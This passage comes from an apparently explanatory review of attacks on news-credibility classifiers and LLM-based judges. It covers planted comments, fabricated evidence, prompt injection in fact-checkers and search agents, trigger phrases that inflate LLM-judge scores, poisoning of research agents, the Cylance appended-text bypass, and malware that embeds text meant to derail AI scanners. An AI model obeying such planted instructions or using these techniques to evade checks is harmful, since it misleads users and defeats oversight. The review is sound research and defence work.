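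| Dataset | Demotion (real to fake) | Promotion (fake to real) |
|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | 36.4% | 47.9% |
| Weibo20 | 39.0% | 31.6% |
| RumourEval-19 | 54.5% | 50.0% |

The attack worked in both directions on all three datasets, and neither was consistently easier. GenFEND therefore lacks the one-sided bias that the TextCNN figures suggest.

The test sets are small, with 182 items for Weibo16, 296 for Weibo20 and 55 for RumourEval-19. Only 16 of the RumourEval-19 items are fake. Even if GenFEND had labelled all 16 correctly before the attack, the 95% margin of error on its 50.0% promotion rate would be about 25 percentage points either way. The researchers trained and tested GenFEND three times, and its scores under attack had standard deviations of only 0.013 to 0.025 on each dataset. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run, but repeating the runs doesn't make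 up for having so few test items if every run used the same ones.

The drops on the two Weibo datasets are too large to be sampling error. The RumourEval-19 scores support the same general conclusion, but they aren't enough to rank the detectors.

### Language models as targets

The last four detectors in the table are language models. Tong and colleagues gave them the article and its comments and asked for a verdict, without training them on the datasets. On Weibo, Qwen2.5-32B did nearly as well as the trained detectors before the attack and much worse than most of them after it. A detector trained on labelled threads has had a chance to learn how much to rely on comments, while a language model without such training has to judge this from general knowledge.

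Qwen's score of 0.282 on Weibo16 could have two explanations. The comments may have led it to label almost every story fake, since a detector that labels all of them fake would score 0.278. Or they may have led it to the wrong verdict they were meant to produce on most stories, since a detector that uses both labels but gets only 28% of the items in each class right would score about the same. A count of Qwen's answers by label would show which happened, and the two faults would need different remedies.

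The size of the fall also depends on temperature, the parameter that controls how much randomness a language model uses in choosing each word. In the main experiments, which used a low temperature of 0.2, Qwen's score on Weibo16 fell from 0.831 to 0.282, a loss of 0.55. When the researchers removed the randomness altogether, it fell from 0.805 to 0.495, a loss of 0.31, which is still larger than dEFEND's.

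Scores on Weibo16 typically changed by about 0.08, up or down, between the two settings, and Qwen's score under attack changed by 0.21. Tong and colleagues consider their conclusions stable because the average difference was only 0.004, but rises and falls cancel out in that average. All four models also lost accuracy without the randomness, which still supports the conclusion that comments mislead them, but the scores vary too much for exact comparisons between a language model and a trained detector.

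Gemma's results in the main experiments are of little use, because its score was close to the "always fake" score even before the attack. Three of the four models had also apparently written some of the comments they were judging. Llama had not, and its score still fell from 0.598 to 0.324 on Weibo16, so models' familiarity with their own writing can't fully explain the results. All four models are small by current standards, and the results may not hold for the strongest models available now.

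### The number and type of comments

Tong and colleagues tested their own detector before its special training and found a puzzling success rate of 14.5% with no malicious comments, about half the rate with three.

One possible explanation is that the tests replaced the genuine comments. The researchers say that the test set for each type contained only comments of that type. If "no malicious comments" meant no comments at all, the 14.5% would be the share of verdicts that changed when the detector lost its genuine comments, and the malicious comments would account for only the other half of the rate measured with three of them. The same doubt applies to the F1 scores, because the dataset statistics list exactly six comments per test item, and if all six were malicious, no genuine comments remained. But elsewhere the researchers describe the attack as adding comments to the existing ones,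 so this explanation is uncertain.

A useful control would add the same number of harmless comments written by the same language models. Without it, researchers can't rule out that some of the damage comes from unfamiliar writing or the loss of genuine comments, rather than from anything misleading in the new ones.

Emotional manipulation had the highest average success rate, at 28.3%, followed by logical confusion at 24.1% and fact distortion at 20.6%. A careful reader would probably be swayed in the reverse order, because an invented hospital figure gives some reason to doubt the article, while fear and outrage are much weaker evidence. The detectors may have been reacting more to tone than to content.

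However, the three types overlap too much for firm conclusions. The comment about hidden deaths counts as emotional manipulation, but it also invents a fact, and the one about 47 new cases accuses the hospital of a cover-up. The researchers also class the conspiracy theory that the Boston Marathon bombing victims were actors as emotional manipulation, though it is mainly a false factual claim. To separate tone from content, they would need pairs of comments that make the same claim, one calmly and the other angrily.

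### Whether the comments pass as human

Two graduate-level annotators rated 540 of the comments, 30 for each combination of dataset, label and attack type. A comment passed if it was relevant to the story, sounded like a real user and matched its intended type. The pass rates were 92.1% for fact distortion, 90.3% for logical confusion and 89.4% for emotional manipulation. The annotators' agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

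An automated comparison gave a similar result. The researchers turned the comments into vectors and measured how far each one lay from the centre of the genuine comments. On average, the malicious comments were only 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations further from the centre than the genuine ones, depending on their type. A filter that rejected comments far from the centre would therefore have to reject many genuine ones to catch most of the malicious ones. It might do better against Malcom, some of whose comments were only loosely related to the article.

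The annotators also judged whether each comment could plausibly mislead someone, but a comment could pass without meeting this criterion. Tong and colleagues didn't have people judge the stories with and without the comments, whereas Jia and Liang did this with their paragraphs. The annotators' ratings support the claim that a moderator would probably leave such comments up, but they don't measure how often a human reader would have changed the verdict too. Readers could do so quite often when a comment invents a hospital's case numbers.

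## Experiments in which a language model judges credibility

A prompted language model has no separate branch for comments and no final layer trained on labelled news. Its operator writes instructions, adds the article and its comments, and submits everything as one text. The model then computes

P(verdict | instructions, article, comments),

the probability of each possible answer given all the words it has received. Markers can show where the comments begin and end, and some defences rely on them, but the markers are just more words in the same text.

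Added text can change the verdict in three ways. Suppose a true story reports that a city has closed a bridge for repairs. A planted comment can give false evidence, such as a claim that the city's website lists the bridge as open. It can also contain an instruction that tells the model which verdict to return, which is called prompt injection. Finally, several accounts can create an apparent consensus by calling the story fake without giving a reason. False evidence and apparent consensus can also change the verdict of a trained detector such as dEFEND, but prompt injection works only on a model that follows written instructions.

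Many experiments combine these routes. In tests by Tong and colleagues, the comments that misled Qwen2.5-32B contained invented facts and also gave the appearance of agreement, so the fall in the model's score can't be attributed to either one.

### False evidence

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, asked seven language models to rate false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). They based the 4,800 claims on real news articles and had GPT-4.1 invent supporting evidence, such as expert statements and leaked reports. GPT-4.1 drafted the evidence, then checked it against well-known facts and rewrote it to remove any conflicts.

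For claims that distorted the original article only subtly, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 without evidence, 1.72 with the first drafts, and 3.91 after three rounds of rewriting. A single rewritten item raised GPT-5's ratings by 85%.

Weak evidence lowered GPT-5's score slightly, to 1.72, which suggests that the model does not treat everything in its input as credible. The rewritten evidence was much harder to fault, and experts judged 89.5% of it credible. A careful reader who couldn't look anything up might have made the same error, as with the invented denial from a ministry. Because all the claims were false, the experiment can't show whether fabricated evidence raised the models' scores any more than genuine evidence that looked equally good would have.

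Qwen-turbo was easier to mislead when it reasoned before answering. With the rewritten evidence, its average rating on the subtle claims was 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without, although the two versions gave almost the same ratings when there was no evidence. Wan and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model builds on the premises it receives. Reasoning made little difference in Akimitsu's economics test, where the added passage was irrelevant and gave the model no premises to build on.

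The quality of the evidence mattered less in a forecasting experiment described in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which added one misleading article to the material for each question. The model treated any plausible article as strong evidence but openly cited it in its reasoning. An operator who read the reasoning could see which article had influenced the forecast, but not that it was misleading.

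*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested fact-checking systems, which are closer to credibility classifiers because they return a verdict. Two of the systems, DEFAME and InFact, break a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each, and combine the answers. A third, called Simple, searches once for the whole claim. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers planted texts among the roughly 820 web documents available for each claim, and used only claims the system had judged correctly before the attack. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse, with about eight planted texts per claim.

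| Planted text | DEFAME | InFact | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion that the claim is true or false | 17.8% | 14.6% | 24.2% |
| Instruction to return a particular verdict | 19.3% | 16.1% | 34.7% |
| General false evidence | 24.5% | 31.8% | 25.7% |
| False evidence tailored to the system's reasoning | 42.4% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

The tailored attack uses the explanation that accompanies a fact-checker's verdict. One system rejected the claim that a New Zealand food bill banned gardening, with the explanation that the bill did not restrict personal gardening. The attack countered this with text stating that the bill had strict registration rules that severely limited personal gardening.

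The explanation helped mainly by showing the attacker which points to target. When the researchers stopped using it to word the false answers, the success rate against DEFAME fell only from 42.4% to 40.9%. The rate fell to 34.6% when they spread the planted texts evenly over the smaller questions instead of concentrating them on the ones that mattered most to the explanation. A credibility classifier that shows users its reasons could help an attacker in the same way.

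These rates probably include some verdicts that would have changed without an attack, because the systems ran with high randomness. The comparison doesn't include a repeat run without planted text, so the rate for the bare assertion is the best available baseline. On DEFAME, the rate for tailored evidence is about 25 percentage points higher.

### Instructions in the added text

Against DEFAME and InFact, a planted instruction worked only slightly better than a bare assertion, partly because the systems search for texts relevant to their smaller questions, and an instruction is rarely relevant. Planted instructions made up 16% of the texts that InFact retrieved, compared with 25% for tailored evidence. But general false evidence made up only 21% and still reversed about twice as many verdicts as the instructions did.

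The instruction worked better against Simple, where it beat the bare assertion by ten points and also beat general false evidence. With eight times as many planted texts, false evidence was ahead again, at 56.6% to the instruction's 40.0%. A credibility classifier that puts an article and its comments into one prompt is more like Simple than like DEFAME or InFact, and a comment would reach the model without having to be retrieved. It may therefore be more vulnerable to instructions than those two systems.

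Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* that more recent models rarely obeyed hidden instructions. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and let the models search the web for answers. A program replaced one or more of the top search results with planted pages. The attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

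| Planted material | Average success over 13 models | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| One page with a hidden instruction | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| One page with a hidden false fact | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The two hidden-text attacks allow the fairest comparison between instructions and false evidence, because they placed text in the same parts of a page's code and differed only in wording. The instructions succeeded in 2 of 572 trials and the false facts in 14, eight of them with Gemini 3 Flash, so neither had much effect. Chen and colleagues did not test visible instructions, the kind a planted comment would contain.

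*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites a much higher success rate, 98.6% across several models. The paper is about researchers who hid instructions in their manuscripts to get favourable reviews from language models. In the author's own test, however, the hidden text had no effect when the user had explicitly asked for critical comments, which suggests that the operator's instructions can matter a great deal. None of these experiments put an instruction in a comment under a news story, so it is unknown how often such a comment would change a credibility verdict.

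### Apparent consensus

Agreement between people is good evidence if they reached their opinions independently. If a hostile comment is twice as common under fake stories as under real ones, five independent hostile comments multiply the odds that a story is fake by 2⁵, or 32. If one person wrote all five, they should count as one comment and only double the odds. A model that receives only the text has little evidence of which case applies.

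Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when more distinct sources supported the attacker's product, but repeating the same source did not help. The most effective attack used three pages that cited one another, even though they shared a single origin and should have counted for less than three independent reports. This attack cannot be compared exactly with planting a single page, because it also removed two more genuine results.

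*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) did find an effect of repetition, using invented facts so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. The models preferred information from more credible sources, but repetition could reverse this preference, and changing the prompt did not prevent this. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues' models also had genuine search results to consider. The difference may hardly matter in a comment section, because an attacker can easily have a language model reword the same opinion many times.

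These experiments do not isolate the effect of consensus, because each planted page also gives the model information about the product. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tests this effect more directly in models that choose the better of two answers, by adding one line stating that 90% of people prefer a particular answer, with no argument for it. Adding a similar line about a news story would show how much a credibility verdict depends on reported opinion alone.

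*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) also studies consensus. A model answers a question alone, sees six simulated answers from others, and then answers again. The researchers varied how many of the six answers agreed and whether labels presented the respondents as authorities. As the title indicates, misleading a model was easier than correcting it. If this also holds for news, planted comments could overturn a correct verdict more easily than genuine readers could correct a wrong one.

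In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product in 264 attacked cases, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4% of them. But a model that resists this attack can still misjudge sources. In a smaller test about installing add-ons for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a legitimate platform in eight of ten cases without any attack. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite error, accepting fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. A credibility classifier that was too suspicious would resist attempts to make fake news look real, but it would label some real news fake even without an attacker, and an attacker might easily make it reject more.

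### Short phrases that raise a score

A universal trigger can also work on a language model that gives scores. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) added phrases of up to four words to the end of texts whose quality a model was rating from 1 to 5. To find a phrase, they tried each word in an English vocabulary, kept the one that raised the average score most, and repeated this for the next word. They used the 3-billion-parameter model FlanT5-xl as the surrogate. The resulting phrases were mostly unusual words of praise, rather than evidence or explicit instructions.

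Adding a four-word phrase to machine-written news summaries from the SummEval collection raised the average score FlanT5-xl gave them for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74. The phrase typically moved a summary from the middle of a group of 16 to first place. The researchers needed only 40 summaries to find the phrase.

Transfer to other models was much less consistent. The same phrase raised Llama 2's average score from 3.74 to 4.44 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52 and Mistral's from 1.92 to 1.83. On a set of dialogues, a three-word phrase raised GPT-3.5's score for overall quality from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding a fourth word lowered it to 2.36. The longer phrase was probably too specific to the surrogate model.

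In the strongest transfer result, a one-word phrase raised the average score for how well a reply continues a dialogue from 3.02 to 4.85, but the paper prints identical figures for FlanT5-xl and GPT-3.5. Allowing for rounding, the figures for the individual dialogue systems are all multiples of 1/48, as averages of whole-number scores on the 48 test dialogues would be. GPT-3.5 gave whole-number scores and FlanT5-xl did not, so the figures probably belong to GPT-3.5. If so, one word raised a much larger model's average score close to the maximum.

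Phrases had much less effect when FlanT5-xl compared two texts instead of scoring one. On SummEval, the average probability that it preferred the attacked summary rose from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Little of this difference can be due to the model judging each pair in both orders, because using only one order made it little more vulnerable, if at all. Raina and colleagues had first suspected this cause because a phrase had to work in either position. They also found that the phrases affected UniEval, a model fine-tuned to judge summaries, less than they affected the prompted models.

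A later paper, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), covers many more attacks. It tests 15 of them on 10 judging models and finds no model family that resists them consistently. These models mostly rate the quality of a text, and praise may affect such a rating more directly than it affects a judgment about whether a story is true. The results show that an appended phrase can change a model's score, but they don't measure how often it would change a credibility label.

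### What research agents repeat

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that search the web and write reports with sources. They found that these agents often retrieve the same few Reddit threads and similar pages for many questions on a topic. An attacker could therefore choose a page to comment on without knowing exactly what users will ask.

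One study tested three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions, with GPT-4o-mini writing the reports. A program intercepted the search results and added text that promoted a fictional product or service, so nothing false appeared on the live web. In the main test, it added about 13 words to the search engine's short summary of one page. In another, it added about 130 words to the end of existing Reddit threads, which had a median length of about 1,000 words. The table gives the share of reports that named the fictional product or service when the agent had retrieved the added text.

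| Agent | Summary of one page | Summaries of three pages | Three full threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 50.6% | 61.9% | 52.5% |
| STORM | 48.6% | 52.4% | 40.6% |
| OmniThink | 37.8% | 41.7% | 29.7% |

The range of 38% to 51% for one page covers only runs in which the agent retrieved that page. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the product. The paper's abstract calls the higher range a citation rate, but the detailed results show that it is the share of reports that named the product. Agents cited the altered page in 60% to 100% of the runs in which they retrieved it.

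Surrounding text gave only limited protection. With three targeted pages, using full threads instead of summaries lowered the rates by 9 to 12 percentage points, although the added text was also ten times as long. The added text still made up less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved. Results also varied by topic, though each topic had only a few questions. When STORM retrieved the added text, it always recommended a fictional roadside assistance service but never a fictional cryptocurrency. In another test, with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM named a non-existent compound in 10% of all reports, or 46% of those for which it had retrieved the added text.

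These figures measure what an agent repeats, not whether it labels a source credible. Nobody asked the agents whether the Reddit page was reliable or the product existed, and a model asked directly might be more sceptical. However, the success rates have a much clearer baseline than Malcom's, because no report named a fictional product unless the agent had retrieved the planted text.

A system that rates news sources by searching for information about them could retrieve planted comments if it used a similar process. A short false statement about an outlet could then reach the model and appear in the explanation for the outlet's rating. The rating itself might also change, depending on how the model weighs the statement against everything else it finds, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Chen and colleagues found large differences between models, so GPT-4o-mini's rates may not hold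 for a system built on another model.

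## Evidence from platforms and products in use

In the attacks described so far, researchers chose the classifier and supplied its input. On a real platform, a planted comment can change a verdict only if the classifier takes comments as input. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has said that some of its systems do.

### Meta's use of comments

According to Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018), a classifier in the United States estimated how likely an independent fact-checker was to rate a post false. Its signals included whether users had reported the post, whether the comments contained phrases of disbelief, and whether the page sharing the post had spread a lot of false news before. Facebook used the estimates to decide which posts to send to fact-checkers.

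A planted comment could therefore influence which posts fact-checkers saw, but not what they concluded. A rating of "false" cut a story's future views by more than 80% on average, according to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018). If planted expressions of disbelief sent a true story to a fact-checker, the fact-checker could clear it. But if reassuring comments kept the estimate for a false story low, fact-checkers might never see it unless they came across it independently.

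According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, updated in April 2025, a post that the company's technology predicts to be misinformation may appear lower in people's feeds until a fact-checker has reviewed it. A true story wrongly demoted this way could lose readers while it is still news.

The 2025 update also lists comments expressing disbelief among the signals that Meta uses outside the United States. In the United States, Meta has since ended its fact-checking programme, so the classifier no longer has fact-checkers to send posts to. Meta does not say whether it still uses such comments there for another purpose. *Community Notes* reports that by September 2026 Meta was testing a replacement for fact-checkers in 16 Latin American countries, which keep their fact-checkers until Meta is satisfied with it, and had made no changes elsewhere. Comments expressing disbelief therefore probably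 still affect Meta's predictions in most of the world, though the last explicit confirmation is from April 2025.

In the replacement system, volunteers write notes about misleading posts, and Meta publishes a note if volunteers who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. A note does not reduce the number of people who see the post. To influence this process, an attacker would need volunteer accounts more than six months old, and comments under the post would be of little use.

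Meta doesn't publish how much weight its classifier gives to comments. Research on Twitter suggests that disbelief alone is weak evidence that a claim is false. *Modeling and Measuring Expressed (Dis)belief in (Mis)information* reports that 15% of comments on false claims express disbelief, compared with 12% on true ones. One such comment should therefore multiply the odds that a claim is false by only 1.25 (15/12). An attacker would need eleven such comments to raise the odds tenfold, even if the classifier treated each as independent evidence.

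After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook tried moving comments that contained the word "fake" above all others for some users, according to That's Nonsense's *Facebook tried to combat fake news with bizarre experiment*. This rule was easy to exploit because anyone could push a comment to the top of a true story by including that word. A classifier can learn more from comments than whether they contain one word, as Shu and colleagues' comments-only model did, probably because some expressions of disbelief are more informative than others.

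### Suspected influence accounts on Naver

Naver is South Korea's leading news portal and the main news source for 63% of the country's adults. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-National Information Attacks*, searched its comment sections for accounts that might be working for a foreign state. They started with 70 accounts that South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy had identified in 2024 as persistently promoting foreign interests. They then collected comments from accounts with follower links to these 70, and from everyone who had commented on the same articles. The collection contains 112.7 million comments, written by about 4 million users between 2006 and 2025.

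The researchers used two classifiers. The first labelled individual comments, using signs of foreign origin (such as the writer's region and unusual phrasing), expressions of moral praise or condemnation, and which country the writer praised or condemned. The second combined each user's average scores with behaviour such as how often they repeated themselves and whether they followed any of the 70 known accounts. After removing accounts with no suspicious comments, the researchers were left with 23,998 accounts, or 0.59% of the users.

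The second classifier had an F1 score of 0.94, but the researchers tested it on only 151 accounts, the 70 known ones and 81 ordinary ones. Eighty-one ordinary accounts are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. Even if the classifier had flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence. Among 4 million users, a rate of 0.6% would produce as many flags as the researchers found.

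The 81 accounts were also unusually easy to classify. The researchers had picked 100 accounts at random, read 20 comments from each, and kept only the accounts in which all three readers found no suspicious comments. The 19 excluded accounts were probably the most likely to confuse the classifier. In the full collection, the comment classifier labelled an average of 22% of an unflagged user's comments as troll comments, compared with 67% for a flagged user. Unless influence operations are extraordinarily common, many of the labels on unflagged users must be false alarms.

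Timing provides some separate evidence that the list includes real campaign accounts. The daily activity of the flagged accounts correlated at 0.81 with that of the 70 known accounts, compared with 0.65 for other users. New flagged accounts appeared 51% faster around elections, though other new accounts also appeared 24% faster. These differences are between whole groups, so they can't show how many of the 23,998 accounts belong to a campaign.

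Kim and colleagues call an account "suspected" if their model flagged it. They did not verify that any of these accounts worked for a state. KAIST, the South Korean university that led the study, reported that the team had warned against using the tool to block accounts indiscriminately.

The flagged accounts seem to be writing for human readers. Their suspicious comments mostly condemn South Korea or its politicians, and this was the only type of message that got more likes than dislikes on average. Naver ranks comments by their share of likes, so these comments can rise to the top of a thread. If a credibility classifier took only the top comments as input, it would receive them whether or not their writers were targeting a classifier.

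Suspicious comments from these accounts made up 3.7% of the collection. In Le and colleagues' tests with genuine comments present, Malcom reliably fooled its surrogate classifier when planted comments were about 29% of the thread. The Naver average is far below that, but the share could have been much higher under particular articles, especially soon after publication.

### Suspected machine-written comments

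Kim and colleagues did not test whether language models had written the comments. In 2025, Go, Kim and colleagues presented a detector for comments written by language models in *XDAC*. They trained it on 1.3 million Korean comments from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and a million comments they generated with 14 language models.

The detector relies partly on typing habits. Double spaces, line breaks and similar formatting appear in 26% of the human comments but only 1% of the machine-written ones, and people repeat characters much more often than the machine does. In tests, the detector correctly identified 99.3% of the machine-written comments and 97.4% of the human ones. Human evaluators could barely tell the two apart, judging 67% of the machine-written comments and 73% of the human ones to be human.

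Go and colleagues then ran the detector on 5.24 million Naver comments from January 2023 to August 2024, and it flagged 108,132 of them, or 2.1%. In tests, the detector had wrongly flagged 2.6% of human comments. At that rate, it would flag about 136,000 of the Naver comments even if people had written them all. The false-alarm rate on Naver must have been lower, but false alarms could still account for most or all of the flags.

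The study's headline figure of 27,029 comments is the quarter of the flagged comments with the highest probabilities, not an estimate of how many comments language models wrote. Choosing the top tenth instead would have given about 10,800. The 27,029 comments share stylistic patterns with known machine-written ones, but this is weak confirmation because the detector selects comments for those patterns. The researchers also found accounts they suspected of using language models extensively. That is a better clue, although a person with an unusually tidy style could also be flagged repeatedly.

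The detector probably also misses some machine-written comments. It became less accurate when the researchers added human typing habits to such comments, and real campaigns may use more sophisticated methods. A machine-written comment is not necessarily deceptive, since someone may use a language model to tidy up an honest opinion. In this study, "suspected" means only that a comment resembles a language model's writing.

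The two Naver studies make large-scale manipulation of comment sections plausible, but they don't show how common it is. Neither study shows that anyone was trying to mislead a classifier, or that Naver uses comments to judge the credibility of articles.

### Appended text against an antivirus product

The closest documented case of an appended-text attack on a product comes from antivirus software. Cylance sold a program that used a neural network to score files from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (harmless). Researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber made malicious files pass by appending text to them, as they describe in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019).

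The product ran on the customer's computer, so the researchers could take its scoring program apart and test files on it directly. They found that the model used about 7,000 features, many of which depended on strings of text inside a file. The product also had a short list of program types, including an online game, whose classification could override the model's score. The researchers guessed that the developers had later retrained the model to accept the game, which might have led it to treat the game's text as a strong sign that a file was harmless.

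The results were consistent with the guess. When the researchers copied text from the game to the end of a well-known hacking tool, its score rose from −852 to 999. They then tested 384 malicious files from online collections. Adding the text several times raised the scores further, as expected from a classifier that adds up evidence and counts repetitions. With the repeated text, 88.5% of the files passed as harmless.

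BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the weakness was universal but confirmed that the technique bypassed one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Cylance's own tests found a success rate of 50%, according to the CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Even at that rate, an attacker could easily find a file that passed.

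BlackBerry released a fix within days. The fix added checks for tampering, made the model detect when certain features had too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In September 2019, BlackBerry reported that the testing company SE Labs had altered malware using the same technique and some others, and that the fixed product had caught every variation. SE Labs did the test at BlackBerry's request, and BlackBerry's summary omits the number of files and whether the fix caused more false alarms.

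That same month, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on Cylance's home edition. SE Labs had tested the business edition, which Skylight Cyber could not check, so the two reports are compatible. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published text but thought the remaining features almost certainly still allowed similar attacks.

The Cylance case shows that appended text can defeat a commercial classifier when the attacker can examine the model. Someone attacking a platform's credibility classifier usually couldn't do that, because the platform runs the classifier on its own servers. People may also read a planted comment and report it, whereas text at the end of a program file can go unseen. Skylight Cyber was testing the product, so the case is not evidence that criminals used the method.

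### Malicious code with text for AI scanners

Real attackers have since started adding text to their code for the language models that inspect it. In 2026, the security company ESET reported on a malicious script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon, written as a comment, which has no effect when the script runs. ESET believes the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

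Unlike a planted comment, which aims to change a verdict, this attack aims to prevent one. It would succeed only if the security system treated a refusal as approval or did not check the file by other means. ESET named no product that the comment had fooled, and BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reporting identifies none.

ESET also describes a malicious software package that contained an instruction to report it as clean. Another package repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to push the malicious code beyond the amount of text a model can process. The intent is unusually clear because the added text has no plausible purpose except to influence an automated scanner. The success rate of such attempts is unknown.

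### Why a public case would be hard to observe

There appears to be no well-documented public case of a planted comment changing a credibility classifier's verdict on a live platform. Researchers have mostly avoided creating one. In the Cornell Tech study, for example, Zhang and colleagues altered intercepted search results instead of posting to live sites.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Outsiders usually can't see a platform's credibility scores. If an attack makes a false story look credible, the story stays up without a review, as it would if the classifier had missed it without any attack. An attack that makes a true story look false may reduce its audience, but the publisher can't easily distinguish this from a loss of interest or a change in how the platform ranks posts.

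Proving that a comment changed a verdict requires running the classifier on the same story with and without the comment. Skylight Cyber could make this comparison because it had Cylance's scoring program, but usually only the platform can do so for a credibility classifier. Even if the score clearly changed, the commenter's intent would remain uncertain, because a comment that calls a story fake may come from a sincere reader, from a campaign to persuade other readers, or from someone targeting the classifier. A platform that discovered an attack would also have a reason to withhold the details, since they could show other attackers which comments work.

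## Defences that train the classifier on malicious comments

Adversarial training puts attacked examples into a classifier's training data with their correct labels. A true story with a misleading comment under it still counts as true, so the classifier has to learn not to let the comment change its verdict. In the general form of the method, developers look for the parameters θ that minimise

average over stories of [ max over c in A of L(f_θ(x, C + c), y) ].

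Here x is the story, C its existing comments, y the correct label, L the loss, and A the set of comments an attacker could add. Suppose a detector gives a true story an 80% probability of being real, so the loss is 0.22. If the worst comment in A lowers the probability to 30%, the loss rises to 1.20, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce this larger loss.

Nobody can compute this maximum for comments, because A contains every text that someone might post. Developers have to train on a sample of attacks, and the result depends on which ones they choose. Jia and Liang retrained a reading comprehension model on examples of their attack. The retrained model performed well against that attack, but most of the benefit disappeared when they changed the attack.

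*HAT4RD* (Ni, Li and Kao, 2021) avoids having to choose texts for training by changing the detector's internal vectors instead. It shifts the vectors that represent single posts and whole events in the direction that increases the detector's loss, then trains the detector on the shifted vectors. This may cover many small changes in wording at once. However, a planted comment adds a new vector to the input instead of slightly moving an existing one, so a detector that resists small wording changes may not resist planted comments.

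### Generated replies as training material

*Detect Rumors on Twitter by Promoting Information Campaigns with Generative Adversarial Learning* (Ma, Gao and Wong, 2019) trains a rumour detector against two text generators. One adds doubt to posts about a non-rumour to make it look like a rumour, and the other adds support to posts about a rumour. The generators work on word weights for batches of posts, so their output only loosely resembles a set of replies and is often ungrammatical.

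The generators minimise

L = α L_adv + (1 − α) L_rec,

where L_adv is the detector's own loss with the sign reversed, so a generator does well when the detector does badly. The second term, L_rec, keeps the generators on the subject. It passes a thread through one generator and then the other, and measures how far the result is from the original. The detector and the generators take turns to update their parameters throughout training.

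Phrases such as "fake news" in the comments normally indicate that a post is a rumour. Once the generators have added such phrases to the comments on non-rumours too, the detector has to learn rarer clues, such as a remark that the source is a satirical site. The common phrases remain somewhat useful because the original threads stay in the training data.

With this training, a recurrent detector's accuracy rose from 83.5% to 86.3% on a Twitter dataset and from 74.2% to 78.1% on PHEME. Two simpler detectors gained 1.7 to 3.2 percentage points. The tests show that opposing replies can be useful training material, but they do not measure resistance to an attack because they all used ordinary threads.

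The detector in *Adversary-Aware Rumor Detection* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2021) encodes the text of a thread with BERT and then processes the tree of replies, in which each reply is linked to the post it answers. It also learns how much importance to give each link. The attacker is a generator that writes one reply and chooses where in the tree to attach it. In one example, the probability that a post was a rumour ranged from 30% to 70% depending on where the reply was attached.

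Training has three stages:

1. The generator learns to write the next real reply in a thread while the detector learns to classify threads.
2. The researchers hold the detector fixed and train the generator to reverse its verdicts, with a penalty for text unlike real replies.
3. They hold the generator fixed and train the detector on the attacked threads with the correct labels.

The table gives the detector's accuracy before and after the third stage.

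| Dataset | Before, no attack | Before, attacked | After, attacked | After, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 93.5% | 71.1% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Twitter16 | 90.2% | 59.8% | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| PHEME | 84.8% | 74.9% | 82.5% | 83.9% |

Twitter15 threads have about 28 posts on average, and adding a single reply lowered the detector's accuracy by 22 percentage points. That left it less accurate than a program that labels every thread a rumour, which would score about 74%. The success rates that Song and colleagues report, 25% to 40%, are the share of verdicts that were wrong after the attack, including those that were already wrong before it. The usual definition excludes these, and under it the 25% reported for PHEME would be about 12%, if the attack corrected no wrong verdicts.

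The defence recovered most of the loss and lowered the detector's score on unattacked threads by less than one point. However, the generator had learned to fool the detector as it was before the third stage. An attacker who knew the new parameters would train the generator again, so the result doesn't test the defence against such an attacker, although Song and colleagues describe it as resistance to one. Repeating the second stage against the finished detector would show how much of the 92.4% remains.

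### CogniDir's mixture of attacks

Tong and colleagues train their detector, CogniDir, on malicious comments that language models wrote to distort facts, confuse the logic or manipulate emotions. Each story in the training data gets six of these comments, at first two of each type. After every round of training, the researchers adjust the mixture to include more of the types the detector handles badly.

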